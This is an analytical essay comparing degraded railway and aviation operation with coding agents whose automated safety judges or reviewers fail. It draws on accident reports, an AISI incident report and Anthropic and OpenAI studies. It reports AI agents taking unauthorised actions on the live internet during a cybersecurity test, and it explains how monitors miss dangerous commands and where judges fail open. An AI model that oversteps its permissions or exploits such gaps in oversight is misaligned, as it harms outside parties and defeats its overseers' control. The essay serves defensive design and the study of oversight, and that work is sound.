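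Railways do worst at enforcement, and an AI operator can probably do better. Railways rely on procedure during degraded working because installing spare equipment along thousands of miles of track is expensive. An AI company can remove an agent's database password in seconds. The software that does this, like the heartbeat timer, must run separately from the judge.

### Where the comparison breaks down

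Speed is a single scale, and lowering it always shortens a train's stopping distance and reduces the energy of a collision. Under steady braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train at 40 mph needs only about a quarter of the distance it needs at 79 mph. Collision energy falls in the same proportion. A regulator who is unsure how dangerous a failure is can therefore set a lower speed limit and be confident that it reduces the risk from a collision.

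An agent's actions have no such scale. Slowing the agent helps when another layer is monitoring it. If the log monitor needs two minutes to react, an agent that runs 12 commands a minute can complete 24 before anyone stops it, while one that runs three a minute completes six. But without monitoring, slowing the agent only delays the harm, because a command that deletes the production database does the same damage however long the agent waited before running it.

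Ranking actions by danger is harder than it sounds. Consider three commands:

- Reformatting 10,000 files that are under version control.
- Deleting the only backup of a small database.
- Copying one file of customer records to a public website.

The first affects the most files, but an engineer can undo it in a minute. The second can't be undone, though it may never matter. The third changes nothing on the company's systems but could still be the worst. One action is clearly safer than another only if it is no worse in any respect, and in many pairs neither action meets that test. The company could combine scope, reversibility and privacy into one score, but it would have to decide how many leaked records are as bad as one lost backup, and it couldn't check that decision with a braking formula.

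Another advantage of speed limits is that a train that stays below 40 mph on every mile has stayed below 40 mph for the whole trip. An agent's permissions can be safe separately but unsafe together. An agent may be allowed to read a file of passwords and to send requests to an outside website, but if it reads the file and then sends a request, it can leak the passwords.

Speed is also easier to measure than the danger of a command. A train's equipment can measure its speed continuously, whatever the driver intends, but a script can get past a deny rule under another name. Railways have a mild version of this problem. ORR warns that if staff enter a braking capability that is too high for a train, automatic protection can't supervise its speed and stopping points safely. But staff can weigh and test a train in advance, and the train doesn't change its own data during the journey.

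The most important difference is that a train driver has reasons for caution that an AI agent lacks. When equipment fails, railways hand responsibility to a trained driver who can look out of the window, even though automatic protection exists because drivers make mistakes. This precedent gives some support to letting an agent continue under an instruction to proceed carefully and stop if anything looks wrong. But the driver has passed exams, can lose certification for breaking restricted speed, and will be at the front of the train in any collision. None of this applies to the agent, and if a planted instruction has hijacked it, telling it to be careful may have no effect.

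Blocks probably transfer to AI systems better than speed limits do. A block keeps everything else out of a bounded stretch of track, so a train inside it has little to hit. When the judge is down, a company can do something similar by giving the agent its own copy of the code, with no network connection and no production passwords. Nobody then has to rank the agent's commands by risk, because even the worst of them can destroy only the copy. However, the agent can't migrate live customer records inside such a block, and that is the kind of work for which the company most needed the judge.

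## Accidents during degraded operation

Railway rules for running trains when protection systems are not working assume that staff know what has failed and follow the procedure for it. In several serious accidents, staff kept aircraft or trains moving without knowing everything that had failed, and the limits they applied did not protect against the remaining danger.

### Workarounds that become routine

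Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, has studied how such accidents happen in European air traffic control. In *Scaring Engineers with Degraded Modes*, Johnson and Kilner use "degraded modes" to mean any period in which teams try to maintain a service after critical parts of its equipment have failed. This includes anything staff improvise as well as planned modes with set limits, so *degraded operation* is a clearer name.

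Engineers work around small failures every day, usually without harm, and a workaround that keeps the service running can become normal practice. Its risk often goes unexamined, because engineers usually do formal risk assessments when they buy or upgrade a system, not when they patch one. Meanwhile, the safety margin shrinks, because a spare already in use can't cover the next fault. A mistake that the full system would have absorbed can then cause an accident.

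Staff may not notice that the margin has gone, because some software masks faults or switches to a spare without alerting them. Johnson's *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering* describes a 2008 failure at Dublin Airport, in which a faulty network card flooded the air traffic system with spurious messages. The network's recovery mechanisms masked the symptoms, so the airport's engineers could correct the effects but not find the cause.

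Staff may also be under pressure to keep up the level of service. Some air traffic organisations list the minimum equipment they need, but staff at one told Johnson and Kilner that managers there could waive the list. Several controllers said they would instead cut traffic as soon as they lost a backup, even if the main system still worked, because the next failure would leave them with nothing.

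Johnson's lecture slides describe an incident in which a workaround quickly went wrong. At 14:25, a control centre's backup power unit raised an alarm, and a technician found that it was running on a battery with 13 minutes left. The technician went to report the problem but could not reach the head of department. With six minutes left, the technician returned to the unit and connected the centre's equipment directly to a generator, without the usual voltage control. Within minutes, three quarters of the radar displays had failed. The supervisor closed the airspace at 14:45.

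Johnson and Kilner drew their account from accident reports and from site visits, interviews and workshops with air traffic staff. They concede that this method is less objective than a controlled study. Their account is good evidence that workarounds are common and that some engineers worry about them, but it doesn't show how often workarounds lead to accidents.

*Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, by Edwards and Lee, draws on interviews with 12 retired controllers in California. The same failure could have a severe effect or none, depending partly on whether controllers expected it, how suddenly it came and how long it lasted. Failures also made one another worse. For example, a thunderstorm adds to a controller's workload when a broken tool has already made each task slower.

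### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for the airspace, and technicians had started work on its computers 25 minutes before the collision. The German accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) shows which protections the centre had lost.

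| Protection | State that night | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Visual conflict alert on the radar screens | Off from about 21:13 | An audible alert, which sounded at 21:35:00 but which nobody heard |
| Automatic matching of radar targets to flight plans | Off for new targets from 21:18 | Matching by hand |
| Direct phone lines to neighbouring centres | Off from about 21:23 to 21:34 | A backup phone system, which was faulty |
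| Second controller | Resting from about 21:15 | An assistant who was not qualified to control traffic |

The rules for this fallback mode required controllers to keep aircraft at least 7 nautical miles apart instead of 5. This was a weak substitute, because the extra 2 miles gave the controller only about ten more seconds. The two jets were about 64 miles apart 5 minutes and 21 seconds before they collided, so they were closing at about 12 miles a minute. Nobody reduced the traffic or required the second controller to stay.

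The visual alert would have given the controller much more time. Its designers set it to appear two minutes before two aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other. At their closing speed, the jets would reach that distance about 32 seconds before the collision, so the alert would have appeared at around 21:33:00. According to BFU, he could have kept the jets properly separated by ordering a normal descent as late as 21:33:49, but he gave the order a minute later, at 21:34:49.

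By then the Zurich controller was working at two stations. A delayed airliner was approaching the airport at Friedrichshafen, and he had spent time trying to phone the airport on the faulty backup line. Controllers in Karlsruhe, who had received an alert on their own equipment, tried eleven times to phone him, but nobody had told them that Zurich's lines would be off.

The failures in Zurich explain only part of the accident. Each jet carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system independent of the ground. TCAS commands directed the cargo jet to descend and the passenger jet to climb, but the passenger jet's crew followed the controller's order to descend. Simulations showed that the first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had obeyed them. BFU also thinks the controller's late order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. International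 rules were not clear enough about which instruction a crew should follow. If two overseers can give an AI agent orders, its operator has to decide in advance whose orders prevail.

The staffing that night fits Johnson's account of routine workarounds. For years, one controller had worked alone during quiet night hours while the other rested, and managers tolerated it. In May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft get too close while working alone. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but the fallback mode removed that scale on the night of the collision.

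The upgrade was planned, but its effects still surprised the controller. A memorandum listed the affected systems and announced the fallback mode, but it did not explain that the visual alert would be lost or mention the phone lines. Two extra specialists were there to support the night's work, but nobody had told the controller their role, so he didn't ask them for help. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, criticises BFU for offering few insights into how to assess the risks before such an upgrade.

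### Shanghai Metro Line 10, September 2011

*Negligence cited in subway accident* (Wu, 2011) reports the official findings on a Shanghai crash that injured 295 people and killed nobody. About 40 minutes before the crash, construction work at a station cut the power to Line 10's signalling. The investigators also blamed faulty installation of the backup power. Automatic train control was out of action, so staff directed the trains by phone.

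One staff member ordered a train to stop in a tunnel, and another sent a second train towards it. The dispatcher did not know exactly where the trains were, and station staff broke the rules by accepting the order. The second train's driver braked on seeing the stationary train but hit it at 35 km/h.

Trains were running more slowly than usual, according to a company statement quoted by the Associated Press (2011). But a lower speed could not replace the signals' main function of keeping two trains off the same stretch of track. The train was still going too fast for the driver to stop in time. After braking, it was moving at about 22 mph, above the American ceiling for restricted speed.

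A Japanese underground railway made a similar mistake in March 2010 but was luckier. *重大インシデント調査事例*, a digest of serious incidents from Japan's transport safety board, describes a train that braked automatically about 17 metres after leaving a station because its train control had failed. The control room told the driver to turn the equipment off and continue, but nobody set up the substitute block procedure, which would have kept other trains out of the way. At the last station, the train entered a route occupied by another train, and the driver stopped about 60 metres short of that train.

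### Air France 447, June 2009

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people aboard. According to the French investigators, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot then disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections against dangerous commands.

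When the autopilot disconnected, two copilots had to take over and fly by hand without the captain, who had left the cockpit a little earlier. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Within a minute of the disconnection, their inputs had taken the aircraft outside the range in which it could fly safely. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recover.

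Withdrawing the automation was reasonable because a flight computer that relies on a false airspeed may itself endanger the aircraft. But the change also gave the pilots more freedom to make a dangerous mistake just as they lost reliable information and took on more work. A degraded mode for an AI agent should instead permit fewer actions when information is poor.

The aircraft also couldn't stop while someone worked out what had happened. A company that passes every command to an engineer when its automated judge fails makes a similar handover, but it can pause most coding work until the engineer understands the situation.

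### Tsuen Wan line, March 2019

In the early hours of 18 March 2019, two trains collided near Central station in Hong Kong during a test of new signalling. As Tsang reported for the *South China Morning Post*, one driver was hurt, and service between two major stations stopped for two days.

The signalling system had three computers for each zone. According to Tang (2019), a blogger who relayed details of the official findings, they had the same hardware and common software, but the third received only some of the live data. EMSD, the government department that investigated, traced the collision to an error in programming the third computer's role. When it took over from the primary computer, it failed to establish the data for a crossover, where trains can move between tracks. The automatic protection therefore did not stop two trains from entering the crossover at the same time.

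This was a wrong-side failure like the one on the Cambrian Coast. The railway had replaced one working computer with another that seemed to work, so there was no obvious reason to lower the speed limit or keep the second train away. The test revealed the fault before the system carried passengers, but only by causing a collision. Engineers could look for such an error more safely by comparing the data in the primary and standby computers before any train moves.

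According to EMSD, the government barred further tests with moving trains until the railway had finished the repairs and the department had confirmed the system was safe. The Standard's *MTR completes Tsuen Wan Line new signalling system switch services unaffected* reports that the line has since switched to the new signalling.

### An AI safety test, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately removed some protections. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The most serious targeted a real open-source software project, though AISI found no resulting harm.

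AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. It had no monitor designed to watch the runs in real time. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

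A sandbox still isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, and general security monitoring still covered the traffic leaving the network. This monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised actions began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Meanwhile, the software project's human reviewer had refused the agent's proposed change, serving as the last layer of oversight for AISI's test without having agreed to that role.

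AISI had good reason to turn off the classifiers, since they would have hidden some of the ability it wanted to measure. But turning them off was also a reason to restrict the network more tightly. Open internet access was common in such tests, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not review this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The margin shrank because the agents became more capable while the protections stayed the same, not because equipment failed, as in Johnson's cases.

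AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber tests, and staff will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is introducing monitors that can flag or block actions during a run. It will check more carefully that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because a faulty prompt made some tasks appear impossible. Staff are auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour.

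### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Protections missing | Reduction in activity | Weakness in the fallback | People who had to cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Visual alert, phone lines, second controller | Wider spacing only | Faulty backup phone | One controller |
| Shanghai | Signalling, automatic train control | Lower speed only | Badly installed backup power | Dispatchers unsure where trains were |
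| Air France 447 | Autopilot, some flight protections | None possible at once | Crew not trained for it | Two copilots |
| Tsuen Wan | Train protection at a crossover | Test outside passenger hours | Missing data in the standby | Drivers with no warning from the system |
| AISI | Network limits, cyber classifiers, live monitoring | None | Monitoring not designed for the task | Security staff and an outside reviewer |

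In most of these cases, several protections were missing at once, but for different reasons. In Shanghai, a single power cut disabled much of the protection, which is a common-cause failure. Duplicate equipment on separate power supplies might have helped. In Zurich, technicians and controllers made separate decisions that removed different layers of protection on the same night. Someone there also needed to keep track of everything that was off and refuse the next request to turn something off. The controller at first refused to let the technicians disconnect the phones, but he agreed a few minutes later.

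The limits in Zurich and Shanghai failed because they did not replace what the missing layer did. The visual alert drew attention to a conflict, and wider spacing does not help a controller who isn't looking at the right part of the screen. Similarly, if a coding agent loses the judge that checks its deletions, limiting it to fewer commands per minute is a poor substitute unless someone checks those commands. A ban on deletions would directly address the missing protection.

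A sudden increase in workload is easier to recognise than a gradual one. The Air France pilots lost the autopilot suddenly, and Waymo's remote staff received a surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout. In Zurich, the work built up over about 20 minutes, and the controller thought he could cope and saw no reason to call his colleague back. BFU believes he could easily have resolved the conflict alone if he had noticed it earlier. A rule requiring two controllers whenever the visual alert was off would not have depended on his judgement.

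There is less reason to treat these features as proven causes. All five cases are included because something went wrong, and many uneventful nights may have had the same features. In the Dublin failure, by contrast, controllers who couldn't see aircraft identities on their radar restricted traffic for safety. Chance played a role in the Japanese near miss, which could have become an accident like Shanghai's if the stopping distance had been slightly longer.

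### Accidents and hours of exposure

A list of accidents can't show how much more dangerous degraded operation is than normal operation. Investigators write reports about aircraft collisions, but not about nights when a controller worked alone and every flight landed safely. A fair comparison requires the number of accidents and hours of operation in each condition.

Let A_d and A_n be the accidents during degraded and normal operation, and let H_d and H_n be the hours. The ratio of the two accident rates is

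R = (A_d ÷ H_d) ÷ (A_n ÷ H_n).

R compares the danger of an hour of degraded operation with that of a normal hour, so an R of 5 means the degraded hour is five times as dangerous. The table uses invented figures for a railway that runs trains for a million hours and has 12 accidents, three of them during degraded operation.

| Share of hours degraded | Accidents per million degraded hours | Accidents per million normal hours | R |
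|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 | 9 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 9.1 | About 33 |
| 25% | 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12 | 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 | 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 | About 0.33 |

The same 12 accidents could mean that degraded operation is 33 times as dangerous as normal operation, equally dangerous, or safer. It might be safer because staff cut traffic sharply or took more care.

Three accidents are too few to estimate R precisely, even with accurate hours. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, a count of three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average count. R in the first row could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 96, even if the normal rate were known exactly.

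Hidden failures inflate the estimate. After an accident, investigators look for broken equipment and reclassify the hour as degraded if they find any, but nobody does this after an uneventful hour. Suppose the railway recorded 10,000 degraded hours but really had 40,000, because some failures went unnoticed. The true ratio of accident rates is then (3 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (9 ÷ 0.96), or 8, while the records give 33.

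The accident rate also depends on the choice of denominator. If a control centre handles a quarter of its usual flights while degraded, an accident rate that is unchanged per hour is four times as high per flight. A fair comparison would also match degraded periods with normal ones that had similar weather and traffic. Johnson describes a network failure in November 2009 that forced American controllers to enter flight plans by hand during bad weather in places such as Chicago. If an accident had happened that day, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the failure from that of the weather.

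A long record without accidents can also be misleading. Suppose controllers had worked alone on 1,000 nights without a collision. If the nights were independent, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.3% a night, or roughly one collision a year, because at that risk there would be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 1,000 nights (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record would also provide very little evidence about the risk on nights when the visual alert and phone lines were off too.

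AISI's report is unusual in giving the number of uneventful runs. Agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. They did so in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate may depend heavily on the model. Because every run had internet access on and the classifiers off, these figures can't show how much the missing protections raised the risk.

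After finding four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet, Anthropic also checked for others that nobody had noticed. It searched a larger set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing four by 9.2 million would give a misleading rate, because a web address in a transcript does not prove that the agent was online.

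Companies that run coding agents could collect better data than railways or air traffic control. Their software can record which oversight layers were working each time an agent ran a command, and they can correct the record later if tests show that a layer had failed unnoticed. They could then compare similar commands run with and without each layer working, including the many commands that did no harm.

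## Automated and human reviewers in coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, both use an AI model to review risky actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. If the model gives no answer, the action usually doesn't run. Sometimes the agent asks a person to decide instead, although an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 suggests that people let through far more dangerous commands than the model does.

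### Claude Code without its judge

Anthropic calls Claude Code's automated judge a *classifier*, and the mode that uses it *auto mode*. The server that runs the agent's model may also judge the agent's actions, or Claude Code may send separate requests to a judge model. The table combines Anthropic's guide to permission modes with its list of error messages, both as of November 2026. An unattended run is one that a script starts, with nobody there to answer prompts. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

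| Event | With an engineer present | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode is unavailable at the start | The session starts in Manual mode and asks the engineer to approve risky actions | Manual mode refuses actions that need approval, unless a rule or script approves them |
| The server does not review the session | Claude Code sends its own requests to a judge model | The same |
| The server gives no verdict on an action | The action doesn't run, and the turn ends after ten such responses in a row | The action doesn't run, and the run ends with an error after ten |
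| The judge model is unreachable, or its answer is unreadable | The action doesn't run, but the agent can try again | The same |
| A separate safety check refuses the judge's request | The action doesn't run, and the agent moves on to other tasks | The same |
| The conversation is too long for the judge model, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Claude Code asks the engineer | The action doesn't run, and the run continues |
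| The judge blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session | Claude Code asks the engineer | The blocked action doesn't run, and the run continues |

In an unattended run, then, the agent stops after ten missing verdicts in a row from the server, but not after twenty refusals. There is a reasonable case for this rule, although it looks backwards because only a refusal means the judge has found something wrong. After a refusal, the agent can try a safer command, which the judge will also check. During an outage, every command that needs a verdict fails, and retrying all night only wastes money.

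Starting in Manual mode removes two protections, although it lets the engineer see the risky commands. The first protection is that Auto mode ignores the broadest *allow rules*, which engineers write to let matching commands run without a prompt. Manual mode applies these rules again. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands. It reports that 5% let any command through, and another 43% let through programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. For those users, a Python script that the judge would have checked may run in Manual mode without review.

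Manual mode also lets an engineer approve actions that Anthropic designed the judge never to approve, such as sending company secrets to an outside server. A company can keep these actions blocked when the judge is missing by writing deny rules, which still apply in manual mode.

The default judge in Claude Code is Claude Sonnet 5. If the provider doesn't offer that model, or the company's policy excludes it, Claude Code uses the agent's own model instead, or an Opus model if the agent runs on Fable. The substitute may be a better judge. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and recognising what the user wanted.

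But an agent and a judge that use the same model probably share blind spots. If the model mistakes a folder of customer files for temporary data, the agent may issue a command to delete the folder and the judge may then approve it. Engineers have to search a debug log to find out which model acted as judge, so most are unlikely to notice the substitution.

One of the judge's own checks fails open, as a policy script does when it never runs. An agent can hand part of its task to a *subagent*, a second agent that reports back when it finishes. The judge checks the assignment, then the subagent's actions, and finally its work and report. If the judge is unavailable for the final check, the first agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The danger is limited because the judge has already had a chance to block the subagent's risky actions, but the final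 check is left to an agent that the judge is supposed to oversee.

### Codex and its reviewer

Codex relies more on containment. It runs the agent in a *sandbox*, which by default blocks network access and lets the agent write only in its workspace. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens when the agent needs to act outside those limits. A second AI agent reviews the request, along with a shortened transcript, and approves or denies it. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result another way. The agent may continue with a much safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

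The transcript given to Codex's reviewer usually includes results from the agent's tools, so the reviewer could tell whether the agent had looked up "job abc123" or invented it. But those results may also expose the reviewer to hostile text from a web page. Anthropic removes tool results from the requests that Claude Code sends to its judge.

Codex fails closed, meaning it blocks the action, when the reviewer gives no usable answer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this covers failures to build the request, run the review or read the result. Codex also blocks the action after a timeout, but it reports the timeout separately and tells the agent that this doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Without that distinction, an agent may abandon a sound plan after a timeout or keep retrying an action that the reviewer refused.

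Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code's limit is twenty denials over the whole session, so a long enough session would reach it even if the agent did nothing wrong. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured, the judge would wrongly block about 20 of every 5,000 actions it checked. False alarms alone are very unlikely to produce ten denials in 50 reviews, which is a rate of 20%.

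The original reviewer also had a substitute model. *Add guardian approval MVP*, the code change that introduced the reviewer, had it use GPT-5.4 where the provider offered it and the agent's own model elsewhere. This doesn't seem to have covered every later case. Aident's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found* describes reports from people who run Codex through other providers and get an error saying the reviewer's model does not exist. The main model works normally, and the error appears only when an action needs approval. This is a right-side failure, since the work is blocked and the user notices. Aident suggests going back to manual approval.

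Codex would probably be fail-degraded if its reviewer went down, because it could still take the actions its sandbox allows, which are most of them. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

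But the agent might not have been able to finish 93% of its work. If the third step of a task is to download a package, the agent may have to stop there, even if the next 40 steps need no review.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a script that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, wrote before Claude Code had auto mode. The script sent each pending action to a small model, which approved about 90% of them, and posted sensitive ones to Slack for a person to review. At that rate, people would get far more requests than in OpenAI's snapshot, where the agent stopped to ask about only three of 10,000 actions. The engineer shelved the script when auto mode came out.

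Claude Code has handled a missing response from a person less cautiously than one from the judge. nocode.tech describes a change in version 2.1.198 to the tool that lets the agent ask its user a question mid-task. If nobody answered within 60 seconds, the tool instructed the agent to proceed. These questions were about how to do the work, such as which of two approaches to take, not requests for permission to run a command. The wrong choice can still cause serious problems, and an engineer who is away from the keyboard hasn't agreed to either approach.

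### A test with 1,053 paid testers

Whether a person is a good substitute for the judge depends on how many dangerous commands each lets through. Anthropic compared the two in a study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. Each tester worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

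The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's judge blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the judge blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people rejected six that the judge allowed. Both therefore caught 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither caught the remaining 110.

| | Person rejected | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
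| Judge blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Judge allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

By this measure, replacing the judge with a person raises the number of missed commands from 116 to 910. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the number only from 116 to 110.

People also caught only 5% of the commands that the judge missed, where a backup was most needed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six catches is a small number, but a gap this large would be unlikely if people and the judge failed independently, so some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both.

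The judge's own miss rate of 11% is high when an agent can keep trying. If an agent in an unattended run makes 20 different dangerous attempts, and the judge has an independent 11% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. Variations on a single command would not be independent, so the real chance could be much lower, but a judge that catches most single commands isn't enough to contain a persistent agent.

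The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not account for the whole drop, because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth and may have been less careful from the start.

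### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk and lacked the background knowledge that might lead an engineer to refuse a command. The test could also have made dangerous commands easier to catch, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and each of them saw one. Dangerous commands are rarer in real work, and people are generally worse at noticing rare events.

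The study measures only the dangerous commands that reviewers missed. A reviewer who rejected everything would score 100% but be useless, so a full comparison would include the harmless commands that each side refused. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and its judge would have an advantage if the dangerous commands in the study closely matched the kinds it was designed to block. An independent group should repeat the test with its own commands.

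Other tests found miss rates in the same general range. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked an improved version of the judge with simulated dangerous actions and found a miss rate of 7%. Trębacz and colleagues measured a miss rate of about 10% for Codex's reviewer on actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 4% on a different set of difficult cases. The rate evidently depends on the test, so the 11% figure does not apply to automated judges in general.

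Anthropic's data from real sessions may overstate the judge's advantage over human reviewers, because people choose which mode to use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems. If many others do the same, manual sessions include more work in which serious harm is possible, so their rate would be higher even if people and the judge were equally good reviewers.

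Even with these limits, people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times the share that the testers caught to match the judge. The study is good evidence that handing every command to a person greatly reduces protection, though the eightfold figure may not hold elsewhere.

### Plans and single commands

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. A user who rarely refuses a command may therefore still be willing to object in other circumstances.

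This doesn't show that people are 13 times as good at detecting danger in a plan. Most single commands are harmless, and people reject plans for ordinary reasons such as disliking the design. But a plan shows the purpose of the work and the order of its steps, which a prompt doesn't. An engineer who has never heard of the command to drop a database table may still object to a plan that includes "delete the old customer table before checking the copy".

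Reviewing a plan also can't replace checking commands, because the agent may depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. If the judge is down, the engineer can see from an approved plan what the agent intended, but someone still has to check that the riskiest commands match it.

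### How overseeing an agent wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. The user is trying to get a task done, and the agent produces actions and explanations faster than the user can follow them. The user comes to approve actions by reflex, as Reid and colleagues describe, and to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, the user loses track of the details and gets less practice at the skills needed to find errors.

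The argument builds on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that the decline could reinforce itself. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

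People in the tester study caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which supports part of this argument, but the study can't show whether people lose skill over months. The paper's longer-term evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation, and some of it is preliminary, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the paper doesn't demonstrate it.

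One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They argue convincingly that the job is difficult, but less convincingly that people can't learn it. Developers may well get better at recognising the few commands that deserve attention, but a company choosing a fallback today still has to plan around what its developers can do now.

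Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. According to the paper, they would help, but explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. A clearer display also doesn't help a reviewer who is tired after approving requests for six hours.

Automated judges complicate the argument because they relieve people of most routine approvals. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, and a Nuro engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel. If the judge fails, this engineer may be less tired than one who has been clicking through prompts all day, but will know less about what each agent has been doing. The tester study can't show which effect is larger, because its participants answered prompts throughout the session.

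### When requests arrive faster than answers

Coding agents can overload reviewers even when nothing has failed. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises figures from Meta, where lines of code per developer rose by 105.9% in a year. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of code changes that people reviewed in time fell. Meta introduced an automated reviewer, which has handled more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000 into the code. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. Part of that difference is probably because the system considers the risk of each change and accepts easier ones.

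Suddenly losing an automated reviewer is worse. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, but only three reached the user. If the reviewer fails and every request goes to a person instead, that person has 240 times as many to review.

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions an hour in the same proportions. A person normally gets a request about once every three hours, but when the automated reviewer fails, 72 requests arrive every hour. One engineer working alone, at an average of a minute per request, can answer 60 an hour. The queue therefore grows by 12 an hour and reaches 96 after eight hours.

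Waits get long before the requests exceed her capacity, because requests come in bursts and some take longer than others. If λ requests arrive each hour at random, and she can answer μ an hour with the usual random variation, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait in hours as

W = λ ÷ [μ(μ − λ)].

Here μ is 60.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time needed | Average wait before she starts |
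|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 72 | 120% | Grows by 12 minutes every hour |

A company that plans to keep its reviewer busy 95% of the time will have long waits on an ordinary day. At 72 requests an hour, a second engineer working at the same speed would cut the average wait to about half a minute.

The queue won't grow forever if each agent pauses while it waits for an answer, because a paused agent sends no more requests. With one engineer answering 60 requests an hour, pausing limits the agents to about 830 actions an hour instead of 1,000. This is a modest loss, and the engineer has enough time to read each request.

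But the engineer can also keep up by reading less. To answer 72 requests an hour, she has to cut her average review time from 60 seconds to 50. If the company has three times as many agents, 216 requests arrive each hour and she has less than 17 seconds for each. The queue stays short, and a manager who monitors only waiting times will think the fallback is working. During the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, Waymo's remote staff were visibly late in responding.

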